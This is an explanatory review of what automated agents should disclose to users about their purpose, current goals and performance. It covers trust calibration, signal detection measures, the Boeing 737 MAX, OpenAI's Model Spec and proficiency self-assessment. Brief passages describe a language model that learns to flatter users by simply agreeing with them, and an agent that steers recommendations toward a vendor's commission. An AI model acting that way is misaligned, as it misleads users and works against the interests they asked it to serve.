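# What automated agents should tell users about their goals and performance

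## Why users need information from automated agents

An automated agent is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal on a person's behalf. Examples include aircraft autopilots, satellite navigators that pick a route, robot vacuum cleaners, and programs that search for and book flights. Most research on how people deal with such agents comes from human factors, a field between psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines. Much of this research concerns cockpits, control rooms and military vehicles.

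The user of an agent must repeatedly decide whether to rely on it, by acting on its advice or leaving a task to it, or to step in. This is usually hard because the agent sometimes fails and the user cannot check its work at a glance. The calculation happens out of sight, a full check can take as long as doing the job by hand, and a wrong answer often looks just like a right one. So the user judges the agent by its past results, what the display shows, what the manufacturer wrote, and a general feeling about the machine. In this debate, transparency means making an agent's purpose, current activity, reasons and performance visible to the user.

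### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

Users can rely on an agent when it is wrong (misuse) or reject one that would have been right (disuse). A driver who follows the navigator into a flooded ford, past a sign that warns of the water, is an example of misuse. An example of disuse is a cook who takes the battery out of the smoke alarm after it goes off for a third piece of burnt toast, and so gets no warning of a real fire.

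Parasuraman and Riley described the misuse and disuse of automation in a 1997 paper. They named false alarms as a common cause of disuse. When designers set an alarm's trigger, they trade false alarms against missed events, and they often fail to consider how rare the event is. Suppose a kitchen alarm gives a false alarm on one day in a hundred, and a fire breaks out on one day in ten thousand. Even if the alarm catches every fire, its owner will hear about a hundred false alarms for each true one. A cook who starts ignoring the alarm is right that it is usually false, but ignoring it is dangerous when there is a real fire. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the effect on the people who work with the automation. Abuse can lead to misuse and disuse, so these problems do not always start with the user.

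Trusting automation too much or too little can do more harm in industrial settings. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, opens with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. The review also describes Airbus A320 pilots who trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. As an example of disuse, it cites paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

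Lee and See trace both errors partly to trust, which they define as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust does not always lead to reliance, which is a behaviour rather than an attitude. An operator may trust a controller and still not switch it on, because there is no time or because the effort outweighs the benefit. An experiment showing that a display raises trust on a questionnaire therefore does not show that it improves decisions.

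On this account, designers should aim for calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what the agent can do in the situation at hand. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes it as a state with neither misuse nor disuse. That ideal is demanding, because even a user who knows exactly how reliable an agent is on average will sometimes accept a wrong answer that shows no sign of being wrong.

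Lee and See therefore ask for more than the right average level of trust. They add *resolution*, which is how much a user's trust changes when the agent's capability changes. A user with poor resolution trusts an excellent navigator and a mediocre one almost equally. Lee and See also add *specificity*, which can be functional or temporal. A driver's trust has functional specificity if she relies on the navigator for motorway routes but doubts its arrival times in the city centre, and temporal specificity if she doubts it today because the council closed a bridge this morning. A figure printed on the box, such as "95% accurate", might help users reach the right average level of trust, but it cannot help the driver adjust for this morning's bridge closure.

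Making agents more reliable does not remove users' need for information. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, starts from what human-factors researchers call the automation conundrum: the more reliable an agent becomes, the less likely its human supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively when it fails. A long run of good results gives users reason to stop watching, so they may not be paying attention when the agent fails.

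### What there is to know about an agent

Lee and See sort the information that can support trust into three kinds:

- *Performance* is what the agent does: how reliable, predictable and able it is, now and in the past.
- *Process* is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
- *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether the user is employing it within that intent.

For the navigator, performance is how often its routes are good. Process includes its use of a stored map and live traffic reports to compute them. Purpose is what its makers designed it to do, which is to route cars. This matters to lorry drivers because a route meant for cars may pass under a bridge too low for a lorry.

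These three kinds of information support one another. A user who has watched an agent for months can guess at its methods, and a user who understands its methods can estimate how well it will do on a new task. Lee and See warn that trust suffers when these inferences conflict with one another or with what the user observes. Drawing on research into close relationships, they also argue that trust based on an understanding of motives is less fragile than trust based on reliable performance alone.

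Lee and Moray named the three kinds in 1992, in work on trust in automation. Lee and See later showed that the terms used in fourteen other accounts of trust fit the same three categories. Nearly all of those accounts concern trust between people, such as managers and staff, business partners or couples. Purpose corresponds to benevolence in trust between people. But a paper-mill controller has no goodwill towards its operator, so Lee and See use the designer's intent instead, which supports trust only if somebody has told the operator what it was. This kind of purpose is also fixed when the agent is designed, so it may not reveal what the agent is trying to do now. *Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) separates standing purpose from current task. It puts a robot's reason for existing and its general way of dealing with people into an "intentional model", and its present goal,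 progress, capabilities and errors into a "task model".

Knowing about an agent in general is also different from knowing what is going on, which human-factors researchers call situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes Mica Endsley's standard definition from 1988 and marks its three levels. A person perceives the relevant elements of the surroundings (level 1), comprehends what they mean (level 2), and projects what they will do in the near future (level 3).

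Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a set speed but slows it for traffic ahead. For example, a driver using it perceives that her car has dropped from 110 to 80 kilometres an hour. She understands that it is keeping its distance from a lorry, and projects that it will speed up again once the lorry turns off, perhaps just as she reaches her own exit. A driver who only perceived the drop would not know why the car had slowed, and one who understood the reason but did not project would be surprised when the car sped up at the exit.

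Endsley's levels describe the user's mind, while Lee and See's list describes facts about the machine. A theory of disclosure has to explain how those facts inform the user. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes how the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model draws on both Endsley and Lee and See. Van de Merwe and colleagues point out that every item added to a display is one more thing for the user to read and make sense of, which may take effort. The display may also save effort, since without it the user would have to work out the agent's state unaided. Whether it saves effort overall depends partly on how well it is designed.

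### Two meanings of "transparent"

Engineers use the word "transparent" in two nearly opposite senses. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for the United States nuclear industry, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) complain about the confusion this causes.

In the "seeing-through" sense, a transparent system is one that users do not notice. For example, an operator might steer a robot arm from another room. If the delay is short, the feedback good and the picture immersive, she feels as if she is handling the distant objects directly and stops noticing the technology in between. Designers of computer networks and mobile infrastructure also use "transparent" this way.

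A system is transparent in the "seeing-into" sense when the user can observe its responsibilities, goals, activities, inner workings and performance. The agent must therefore be noticeable. Skraaning and colleagues would prefer to call this "apparency", a term they take from a 1978 work, but the field has mostly kept "transparency". From here on, "transparency" always means seeing-into.

Skraaning and colleagues examine the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, an airliner with an automatic flight-control function called MCAS. They interpret MCAS as a "seeing-through" design, one that is invisible to its users, and cite emails between its developers and the regulator as evidence that this was deliberate. They still accept invisible automation when a function really is fail-safe, because it frees the operator's attention. But this argument depends on the function not failing, and if a hidden function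 does fail, its user is badly placed to notice.

### How experiments count good and bad reliance

To test whether a piece of information helps, researchers need to measure misuse and disuse separately. The cleanest experiments have people make a series of decisions with advice from an imperfect program. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had students choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions, with a program recommending one. They counted accepting wrong advice as misuse and rejecting right advice as disuse. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) used the same measures with a program that was right 80% of the time.

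The table below uses that proportion. The user and her decisions are invented.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 72 | 8 (disuse) | 80 |
| Advice is wrong | 6 (misuse) | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The *hit rate* is the share of right advice she accepts, or 72 ÷ 80 = 0.90. The *correct rejection rate* is the share of wrong advice she rejects, or 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70. The remaining 0.30 is her *false-alarm rate*, the share of wrong advice she accepts. In total, she decides correctly 72 + 14 = 86 times.

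Neither rate means much alone, because a user who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate and a correct rejection rate of zero, yet still gets 80 decisions right without reading anything. Researchers therefore combine the two rates using signal detection theory, which, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, measures separately how well people can distinguish two states of the world and where they set their criterion for responding.

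Signal detection theory assumes that the user forms an impression of how sound each piece of advice is. Correct advice seems sounder on average, but the impressions left by correct and incorrect advice overlap, and each set follows a bell curve of the same width. The user accepts advice when the impression passes some cut-off. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard methods of calculation, which use the function z to convert a proportion into a distance from the centre of the bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.30) is −0.52.

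*Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 1.28 − (−0.52) = 1.81 (the last digit reflects rounding)

A d′ of zero would mean that she cannot tell right advice from wrong at all.

*Bias*, written c, is the position of her cut-off, measured from the midpoint between the peaks:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ × [1.28 − 0.52] = −0.38

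A negative c means that she leans towards agreeing, whatever the quality of the advice.

Now suppose that with a new display she accepts 76 of the 80 right recommendations and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Her hit rate rises to 0.95 and her correct rejection rate falls to 0.50, so she still gets 86 decisions right. But d′ has dropped to 1.64 and c has moved to −0.82, which means the display has made her more likely to accept recommendations and, if anything, slightly worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. Somebody who looked only at the hit rate would miss this and call the display a success, while the total number of right decisions would show no change.

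Despite its name, a "bias" towards agreeing is not necessarily a mistake. When advice is right four times in five, a doubtful case is more likely right than wrong. If both errors do equal harm, the best cut-off is the one that gives this user the most correct decisions. At her original sensitivity, that is c = ln(0.20 ÷ 0.80) ÷ 1.81, or about −0.77, where she would get about 87 right. Her cut-off of −0.38 was therefore a little too sceptical. If accepting wrong advice does four times the harm of rejecting right advice, the best cut-off is exactly zero, and she was too trusting. Whether a display does harm by making people more ready to agree therefore depends on how harmful each error is, which d′ and c do not measure.

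The measures have other limits. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z, so Tatasciore and colleagues move such rates half a trial away from the extreme. For the user who accepts all 100 recommendations, this correction gives a d′ of about 0.54, even though she has not distinguished correct recommendations from incorrect ones. A more serious limit is that the measures require separate pieces of advice that somebody can later mark right or wrong. They therefore don't describe well what happened on the *Royal Majesty*, where the crew received no recommendation to accept or reject, but left a system running and did not check it closely enough for a day.

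### What the views disagree about

Almost everyone in this literature accepts that users need some information about automated agents, because without it they can only guess whether to rely on them. The disagreement is over what users should be told, how much, and by whom. Some researchers put the agent's purpose first, others its current goal and its record at reaching it, and others its reasons and its forecast of what will happen next. Skeptics of all three views suspect that a user with a job to do has limited attention, and that an agent should sometimes keep quiet. Who should provide the information depends on what it is. A manufacturer can state a purpose once, in a manual. An error rate may be more credible from an outside tester than from the company that sells the product. But only the running system can report in time that a sensor failed ten seconds ago.

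## The view that users must know what the agent is for

Lyons holds that users should understand what an agent is for before they judge what it is doing. His intentional model covers much more than a product description does.

On this view, users should first know why somebody built the system, for example to serve customers, look after elderly people or give medical advice. They should also know the general rules it follows in dealing with people. Lyons compares these to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the fictional rules that rank human safety above obedience and obedience above the robot's own survival. Users should know how the robot prioritises general kinds of behaviour. If it can override a human instruction, they should know in advance when and why it might do so.

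Suppose a care robot fetches things for an elderly man and reminds him to take his pills. He has told it never to bother his daughter at work. One afternoon he falls, and the robot phones her anyway. If he knew that it puts his physical safety above his instructions, he would have expected the call. If he didn't, he may well conclude that the robot does whatever it likes, and unplug it.

No manual can list every situation, but a short list of priorities lets the user predict what the robot will do in many of the situations the manual leaves out. Lyons compares this to working with people, since once we know somebody's moral outlook, we can quickly decide whether and how to work with them.

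Lyons and Havig (2014), in *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context*, describe the intentional model as purpose plus "social intent". Pedestrians and other drivers need some idea of how a self-driving car will behave toward them in heavy traffic. Soldiers need to know which ethical rules constrain a robot before they decide how much initiative to allow it. Lyons and Havig also imagine a pilotless aircraft that leaves its planned route while searching for survivors after a typhoon. An operator who doesn't understand why may override it, perhaps just as it approaches the survivors.

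### Why Lyons separates purpose from task

Lyons separates an agent's purpose from the task model, which covers the current task. Users need to know the purpose first because they use it to interpret particular actions. The purpose also stays the same while the agent's current goal changes from minute to minute.

That difference affects where the information should go. Lyons would teach the intentional model, and the analytical model of how the robot reaches its decisions, largely through training. Live displays and exercises with the robot can then supply the rest. He warns that an overcrowded display may confuse people, and a fact that never changes is a poor use of limited screen space.

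Lyons also advises caution with the many experiments that give novices a brief session with a robot. Novices lack a trained operator's background, and he reasons that deeper knowledge could change how people see the robot and how far they rely on it. This is a fair point, but it also makes his own claim hard to test in the usual brief experiments. Neither paper reports an experiment on the intentional model, and Lyons and Havig present their design ideas as proposals for others to discuss and eventually test.

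Some of those ideas look doubtful. Lyons and Havig want a robot's appearance to match its function as closely as possible, so that people can see what it is for. But they also cite a study in which people judged a robot with short hair more suitable for security work and repairs, and one with long hair more suitable for care, though the hair made no difference to what either robot could do. Lyons and Havig also suggest that a robot might tell its user, "My recommended course of action is in your best interests". A manufacturer can program any machine to say that, even if the manufacturer earns a commission on the recommendation. If the statement raises trust whether or not it is true, it doesn't help users calibrate their trust.

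### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is hard to reconcile with the view that users can do without knowing what an agent is for. Its flight-control function MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the nose down in certain situations to make a stall less likely, as Fortune (2018) reported. This was a worthwhile purpose, because in a stall the wings lose lift and the pilots can lose control. According to Boeing's statistics, loss-of-control accidents killed 1,131 people from 2008 through 2017, far more than any other category of accident.

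In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia indicated that the nose was much too high. MCAS relied on that sensor alone and pushed the nose down repeatedly, until the crew lost control and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after a similar sequence. The two accidents killed 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the model.

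Boeing had left MCAS out of its pilot manuals. The Lion Air crew therefore lacked one part of Lyons's intentional model, the knowledge that the aircraft could act against the pilot in this way. They also had little reason to guess it. Fortune described Boeing's philosophy as leaving more authority with pilots, although its newer designs included some computerised limits.

Indonesia's accident investigators found that the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training had made it harder for crews to respond properly, and listed it among the factors that contributed to the crash. Jamieson, Skraaning and Joe (2022), in *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, go further and call the accidents a catastrophic failure of automation transparency. They draw lessons for the design and regulation of nuclear plants.

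Other reviewers examined how Boeing had designed the aircraft and how the regulator had approved it. Endsley told the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives that the investigations had shown the importance of human factors in design, testing and certification. Elias's report for Congress, *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification* (2019), describes how the grounding prompted reviews of certification to find gaps in oversight.

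At least three things went wrong: a sensor gave a false reading, the design let that one reading repeatedly move the aircraft's nose, and Boeing did not tell pilots that the function existed. How much did the last of these contribute by itself?

The same Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault a day earlier but landed safely. According to AIN's *Boeing 737 Max Crashes and Lessons Learned* (2025), an opinion piece in an aviation trade publication, someone in the cockpit's spare seat reportedly identified the problem and resolved it. Boeing hadn't told that crew about MCAS either, but they survived because someone recognised the symptom and knew which switch would stop it. The next day's crew didn't know about the earlier failure, and learning of it might have helped them more than being told what MCAS was for.

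The Ethiopian crash is a different problem for the view, because it happened after Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and the US regulator had ordered new instructions for pilots. The crew cut the power to the motor that MCAS used, as those instructions required, but the aircraft still crashed.

Telling the Lion Air crew about MCAS would probably have improved their chances, but it could not make the design safe. A pilot who knows that MCAS exists to prevent stalls can notice that her aircraft is nowhere near a stall and infer that the function has gone wrong, but she has to do this in seconds, at low altitude, while the controls pull against her. A version of MCAS that compared two sensors and stopped after pushing the nose down once would have protected even a crew that had never heard of it. The accidents are strong evidence against hiding a function that can override its user, but much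 weaker evidence that telling users its purpose is enough.

### Whose goal should the user know?

An agent's "intention" can mean the purpose its designers built it for, the commercial aim of the company that sells or runs it, or the goal the user has given it. These often agree closely enough that nobody needs to distinguish them.

Suppose a program finds and books flights, and its designers built it to match travellers with suitable ones. A woman asks it for the cheapest flight to Lisbon that lands before noon. Two flights land before noon, one at 90 euros and one at 110. The company that runs the program earns a 15-euro commission on the more expensive one, and the program recommends that flight as her "best match". The recommendation fits the designers' purpose, since the flight suits her fairly well, and it fits the company's commercial aim, but it is not the cheapest flight, which is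 what she asked for.

A notice about the commission would give the user a reason to check the price, but a true label such as "This assistant helps you find flights" would not.

The 737 MAX involved a similar split. The designers of MCAS wanted to prevent stalls, and the pilots wanted to reach their destination. The AIN piece blames manufacturers in general for simplifying training and relying on automation to sell aircraft around the world, and it blames airlines for being cheap. If this is right, Boeing's commercial aim helps explain what pilots learned about their aircraft, although it did not affect what MCAS did once it was running.

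Lyons's scheme includes the designers' purpose in the intentional model and the current goal in the task model, but it has no obvious place for the vendor's commercial aim. This may be because he writes largely about military robots, whose operators work for the organisation that bought them, unlike consumers who use free or subsidised programs.

Schwartz, Yaeli and Shlomov (2023), in *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Based AI Automation Agents*, include the goals of the agent and of the vendor that built it among the things users should learn. The agents they discuss use a large language model to plan and to operate software tools over many steps. They argue that clear goals help users understand what the agent can and cannot do, and so keep their expectations realistic.

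That is a good reason to disclose the agent's goals, but it does little to justify disclosing the vendor's. The flight example offers a better reason for that, since a user who knows what the vendor gains can tell which recommendations to check. Schwartz and colleagues offer little evidence on either point, and the experiment they cite in support of openness concerned an agent's reliability.

Their own example shows how easily these goals are confused. At the time, new users of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT saw a welcome message about the company's goal of getting external feedback to improve its systems and make them safer. Schwartz and colleagues count this as a statement of the agent's goal, but it was OpenAI's goal, and a user who wanted help with a letter could not learn from it what the program would try to do with her request. The goal also made OpenAI look good. Vendors who choose their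 own wording will probably tend to disclose aims like this one, so requiring specific facts, such as the commission on each flight, would be more useful.

### Behaviour documents for AI models

A general-purpose language model has no single task, and most people use it without training. Some developers have responded by publishing long documents about how they want their models to behave. These documents are the closest thing such models have to an intentional model.

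OpenAI has published its version, the Model Spec, since 2024 and last revised it on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists the five values around which OpenAI now organises it: faithfulness to human intent, harm reduction, honesty and transparency, respect for people's autonomy, and care. These values can conflict, and OpenAI settles conflicts between instructions with what it calls a chain of command. The October 2025 version sets out the levels of this chain (OpenAI, 2025). In the table, "developer" means a business that builds a product on OpenAI's model.

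| Level | Where the instructions come from | What outranks them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or messages to the model | Root |
| Developer | The business, or defaults in the Spec | Root and system |
| User | The person using the product, or defaults in the Spec | Root, system and developer |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Any of the above, even by implication |

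In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz compared the October 2026 text with the previous version and found this hierarchy essentially unchanged. The hierarchy is close to what Lyons asked for, because a reader learns the model's priorities and that her own instructions rank fairly low.

The reader also learns when to expect a refusal. Most root rules are prohibitions, such as those on helping to cause catastrophes or direct physical harm. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help with a bomb, which the model should refuse. If a user asks the model to mock him, it should generally comply, because the rule against abuse is only a default. When the model cannot carry out an instruction, OpenAI wants it to tell the user and, where possible, carry out the rest of the request.

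OpenAI's current position is that the model may raise a concern about a user's choice but should not override it for the user's own good. Mowshowitz gives the example of a user who has told the model not to let him order sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a lava cake, the model should check with him first. If he asks for one "even though I told you not to", it should place the order. Mowshowitz would prefer to let people bind themselves more firmly. Either rule is defensible, but they lead to different behaviour, and a user who wanted help with his diet would need to know which one applied.

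OpenAI also addresses hidden aims in a section called "No other objectives", which its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record as added in September 2025. In that section, the company commits to optimising the model's responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on its site that doesn't benefit the user. It has also promised never to use hidden system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to compromise the model's objectivity on purpose. OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, and it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously.

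These commitments cover only part of the flight-booking problem, because they concern OpenAI's intentions and not those of a travel company that builds a booking program on the model. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about a developer's instructions or share the developer's goals. It promises to be transparent about the important rules behind the model's behaviour in its own consumer products, and it encourages other businesses to do the same but doesn't require it. Somebody who chats with a shop's customer-service program can therefore learn from the Model Spec that the shop's instructions outrank hers, but not what those instructions are.

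Some also suspect that the published document leaves out things that matter. One objection on the LessWrong page of *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* is that good principles for public models offer little reassurance if the company's internal models follow instructions to serve OpenAI. OpenAI's answer addresses only part of this objection. It says that the public text may leave out details but is fully consistent with the behaviour OpenAI intends.

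Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes this as a set of written principles that guide the models' behaviour and make the values behind them more visible. Mowshowitz argues that the constitution differs in kind from OpenAI's Model Spec, because the Model Spec consists of rules of action while the constitution emphasises character and virtue. He thinks OpenAI's latest revision has increased the difference.

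Lyons asked for both rules and a description of character, since he wanted users to know a robot's moral outlook as well as its priorities. Rules make it easier for users to predict refusals, and outsiders can check whether a model has broken one. A description of character may be a better guide in situations that no rule covers, but it is much harder to tell whether a particular answer fits it.

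### What a stated purpose cannot tell the user

Lyons's own example of a rescue robot shows one limit of knowing an agent's purpose. Suppose the robot has been hovering over the same spot for several minutes. This is normal if it is checking a victim for signs of life, but something is probably wrong if it is supposed to be returning to base. Its purpose is search and rescue in both cases, so an operator who knows only the purpose cannot tell whether to step in. The intentional model alone is therefore not enough, which is consistent with Lyons's view that users should have the task model too.

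Machine learning adds a different problem, because a trained model may not behave as its developer planned. Engineers wrote the rules for MCAS, and it followed them even when its sensor was wrong. Nobody writes a language model's behaviour line by line. The developer decides how the model should behave and then trains it towards that behaviour.

OpenAI openly describes the Model Spec as partly a target, and usually aims to write it for behaviour up to three months ahead. Training may lag behind the text or teach something that contradicts it, and training can never cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For example, a model that is rewarded for agreeing with users who are mostly right may learn to recognise good arguments or may simply learn to agree, and the difference won't show until a user is wrong.

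Developers and outsiders now test for such gaps. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) present OpenAI's test suite for how well its models follow the document. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of models from several developers, reports that significant gaps remain despite the developers' promises. CNA reported that when OpenAI published the October 2026 version, the company said its current models did not yet fully reflect it.

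A published purpose is still useful as a standard. OpenAI argues that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. Similarly, a pilot who knows what MCAS is for can recognise that it has misfired. If a chatbot steers a user towards a product because the sale earns its developer money, a user who has read "No other objectives" can call that a fault and complain. But she has to notice the steering first, and she can't tell from the document whether a particular recommendation was made for that reason.

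## The view that users must know the current goal and how well the agent performs

Lyons proposes a task model, through which the user should understand the steps of the task, what the robot is currently trying to do, how much progress it has made, what it can do under present conditions, and what errors it has made. An operator who knows only that a robot is meant for search and rescue, for example, cannot tell whether it should be hovering where it is.

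### Task, goal and progress

Lyons breaks a rescue mission into seven steps: identify where the emergency is, calculate a route, travel there, search for victims, check them for signs of life, notify emergency personnel, and return to base. If the robot displays this list before take-off, the operator can check that the robot has the right task and easily add a missing step, such as notifying the ambulance crew, which would be hard to do later.

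During the mission, the robot should display the step it is on. If an operator reads "returning to base" while the robot hovers, she has reason to suspect a fault. This is probably the best argument for displaying the current goal, because an operator who compares it with the robot's movement can notice faults that the robot's self-monitoring misses.

Progress is harder to report. Lyons grants that the robot would have to monitor its own progress toward its goal, and that this may be very complex for non-physical tasks. Even in a physical search, a robot can report that it has flown over 70% of a valley but not what share of the victims it has found, because nobody knows how many there are.

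In *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021) developed a precise method for BDI (belief, desire and intention) agents, which keep separate records of facts about the world, goals, and plans in progress. The programming language they started from discarded a plan once no further step was possible, without recording whether it had succeeded or failed. They added four labels that a user can read: pending, active, success and failure.

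Their method measures progress by counting steps. Before the mission, the program lists every sequence of steps that could complete the task. Progress is the position of the latest step divided by the length of the sequence. At the third of four steps, the display shows 75%. If that step fails and the agent switches to the second step of a five-step plan, the figure drops to 40%. The drop may annoy people, but it is accurate and shows that something went wrong.

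However, the figure measures progress in steps, not time. A rescue robot that has just begun to search for victims is on the fourth of Lyons's seven steps, or 57%, but calculating a route takes seconds, while searching a valley may take all afternoon. An operator who plans her work around that 57% will plan badly unless someone has told her what it measures.

Archibald and colleagues also let designers write rules that alert a person when a particular state occurs. In their example, a drone with a failing engine lands, parks and sends its coordinates to a human teammate, who might not otherwise check the status display for some time.

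### Capability in the conditions at hand

Lyons also wants the robot to report what it can do in the place where it is working. In his example, the search area is mountainous, which makes the robot's sensors less reliable at detecting life signs. An operator who learns this can send a different aircraft, send a human search party, or let the robot carry on and treat its results with more caution.

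This part of the task model overlaps with what Lyons calls the environment model, which covers terrain, weather, possible hostility and time limits. Suppose hostile fire forces the robot to fly higher, where its sensors work less well. If the display shows only the altitude, the operator has to work out the consequence herself, and she may not know the sensors well enough to do so. A message such as "Detection less reliable at this height" states the consequence directly.

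A single reliability figure can mislead her even when it is accurate. Suppose the robot detects 95% of victims on open ground and 60% in the mountains, and 80% of victims are on open ground. (These figures are invented.) Its average detection rate is

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 60% = 76% + 12% = 88%

Of every 100 victims, the robot misses 12, and eight of those are among the 20 people in the mountains.

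Suppose that a human search party finds 80% of victims in either terrain. An operator who knows only the robot's average will always send the robot, because 88% is better than 80%, and will find 88 victims in 100. If she knows its rate in each terrain, she will send the robot over open ground and people into the mountains, and will find 92 (76 on open ground and 16 in the mountains).

The average also misleads the operator when the robot finds nobody. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that a victim is in an area, and the robot never reports a victim who isn't there. If the robot finds nobody, the chance that a victim is there is 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or about 5%, on open ground and 0.40 ÷ 1.40, or about 29%, in the mountains. The average would give her about 11% in both places, and she might call off a search in the mountains because of it.

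The figure for "mountains" averages over bare rock, forest and snow, but splitting it into finer categories isn't always better, because each would contain fewer past missions. If the 60% comes from 12 detections in 20 trials, the true rate could plausibly be between about 40% and 80%. A manufacturer that has tried the robot in snowy forest only twice has no useful figure for those conditions. There, the agent needs a way to estimate its ability that doesn't depend on a long record.

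### How an agent can estimate its own proficiency

An agent can assess itself before, during or after a task, and the timing affects what the user can do with the result. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, give the example of a dispatcher who supervises a self-driving delivery truck. Before the run, she decides whether to send the truck. During the run, she may need a new assessment if a road closes. Afterwards, she can decide whether the truck needs better software or hardware.

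Their method, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, divides the assessment into five factors. The examples in the table are invented.

| Factor | What it estimates | Example for a rescue robot |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Whether the likely results meet the user's standard | Most simulated flights find the victim before the battery runs low |
| Solver quality | How good the agent's planning is compared with a trusted planner | The onboard computer had time to compare only a few routes |
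| Model quality | How well the agent's model fits the real task | The map predates a landslide |
| Alignment quality | How well the agent's objectives match what the user wants | The robot minimises flying time, but the operator wants thorough coverage |
| Past experience | How the agent has fared on such tasks before | The robot has never flown in snow |

Outcome assessment has the clearest formula. The agent simulates the task many times and gives each result a score, z. The user, or somebody acting for her, sets the lowest acceptable score, z\*. The agent then calculates how far the results exceed that standard on average, counting results below it as zero, and how far they fall short on average, counting results above it as zero. Israelsen and colleagues call these the upper and lower partial moments (UPM and LPM):

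UPM = ∫ (z − z\*) f(z) dz, over all z above z\*

LPM = ∫ (z\* − z) f(z) dz, over all z below z\*

I_O = (UPM^k − LPM^k) ÷ (UPM^k + LPM^k)

Here f(z) is the estimated probability density of the results, and k is a positive number that sets how steeply the score changes around zero. With k = 1, the score I_O is the difference between the two averages divided by their sum. It runs from −1, when every simulated result falls short, to 1, when every result is good enough.

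One of their test cases has two equally likely results, 25 and −5, with a standard of zero. The UPM is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 and the LPM is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so I_O = (12.5 − 2.5) ÷ (12.5 + 2.5), or about 0.67. If the user raised her standard to 10, both results would be 15 away from it, and the score would fall to zero even though the agent was no worse than before. A confidence score therefore means little to somebody who doesn't know the standard behind it.

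The truck in their simulation carries doughnuts through a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. It loses 100 points for each time step, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and gains 1,000 if it arrives. To meet a standard of zero points, it has to arrive within ten steps. On one typical map, 10,000 simulated runs ended in capture slightly more often than in delivery, so the score was negative even though the truck was following the best possible plan. Better planning software would not have raised the score, because the task was hard. This is a good reason to report solver quality separately.

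A score between −1 and 1 is not much use to most people, so researchers have converted such scores into words. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), a robot simulates each task 100 times and converts the score into one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good". A score of 0.67 counts as "good", and the user reads that the robot has "good confidence in navigating to the goal".

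That sentence can hide a small chance of a very large loss. Imagine a second robot with a 99% chance of scoring 5 and a 1% chance of scoring −99, perhaps because it might crash into a hiker. Its UPM is 4.95 and its LPM is 0.99, so its score is also 0.67, and its user also reads "good confidence". Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. As one remedy, they mention raising the distances from the standard to a higher power, which gives large losses more weight. With squared distances, the first robot's score rises to 0.92 and the second's falls to −0.60. But squared distances are harder to explain to a non-specialist, and somebody still has to decide how much a rare disaster should count.

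An accurate score is also only the first stage of a cycle. The agent must communicate the score, the user must understand it, and ideally the agent then picks up how the user has responded so that it can correct a misunderstanding. If the user takes "good confidence" to mean that nothing terrible will happen, she has misunderstood the score. The scores can still be useful. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) report in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* that the scores improved the results of people who had to decide whether to dispatch the truck.

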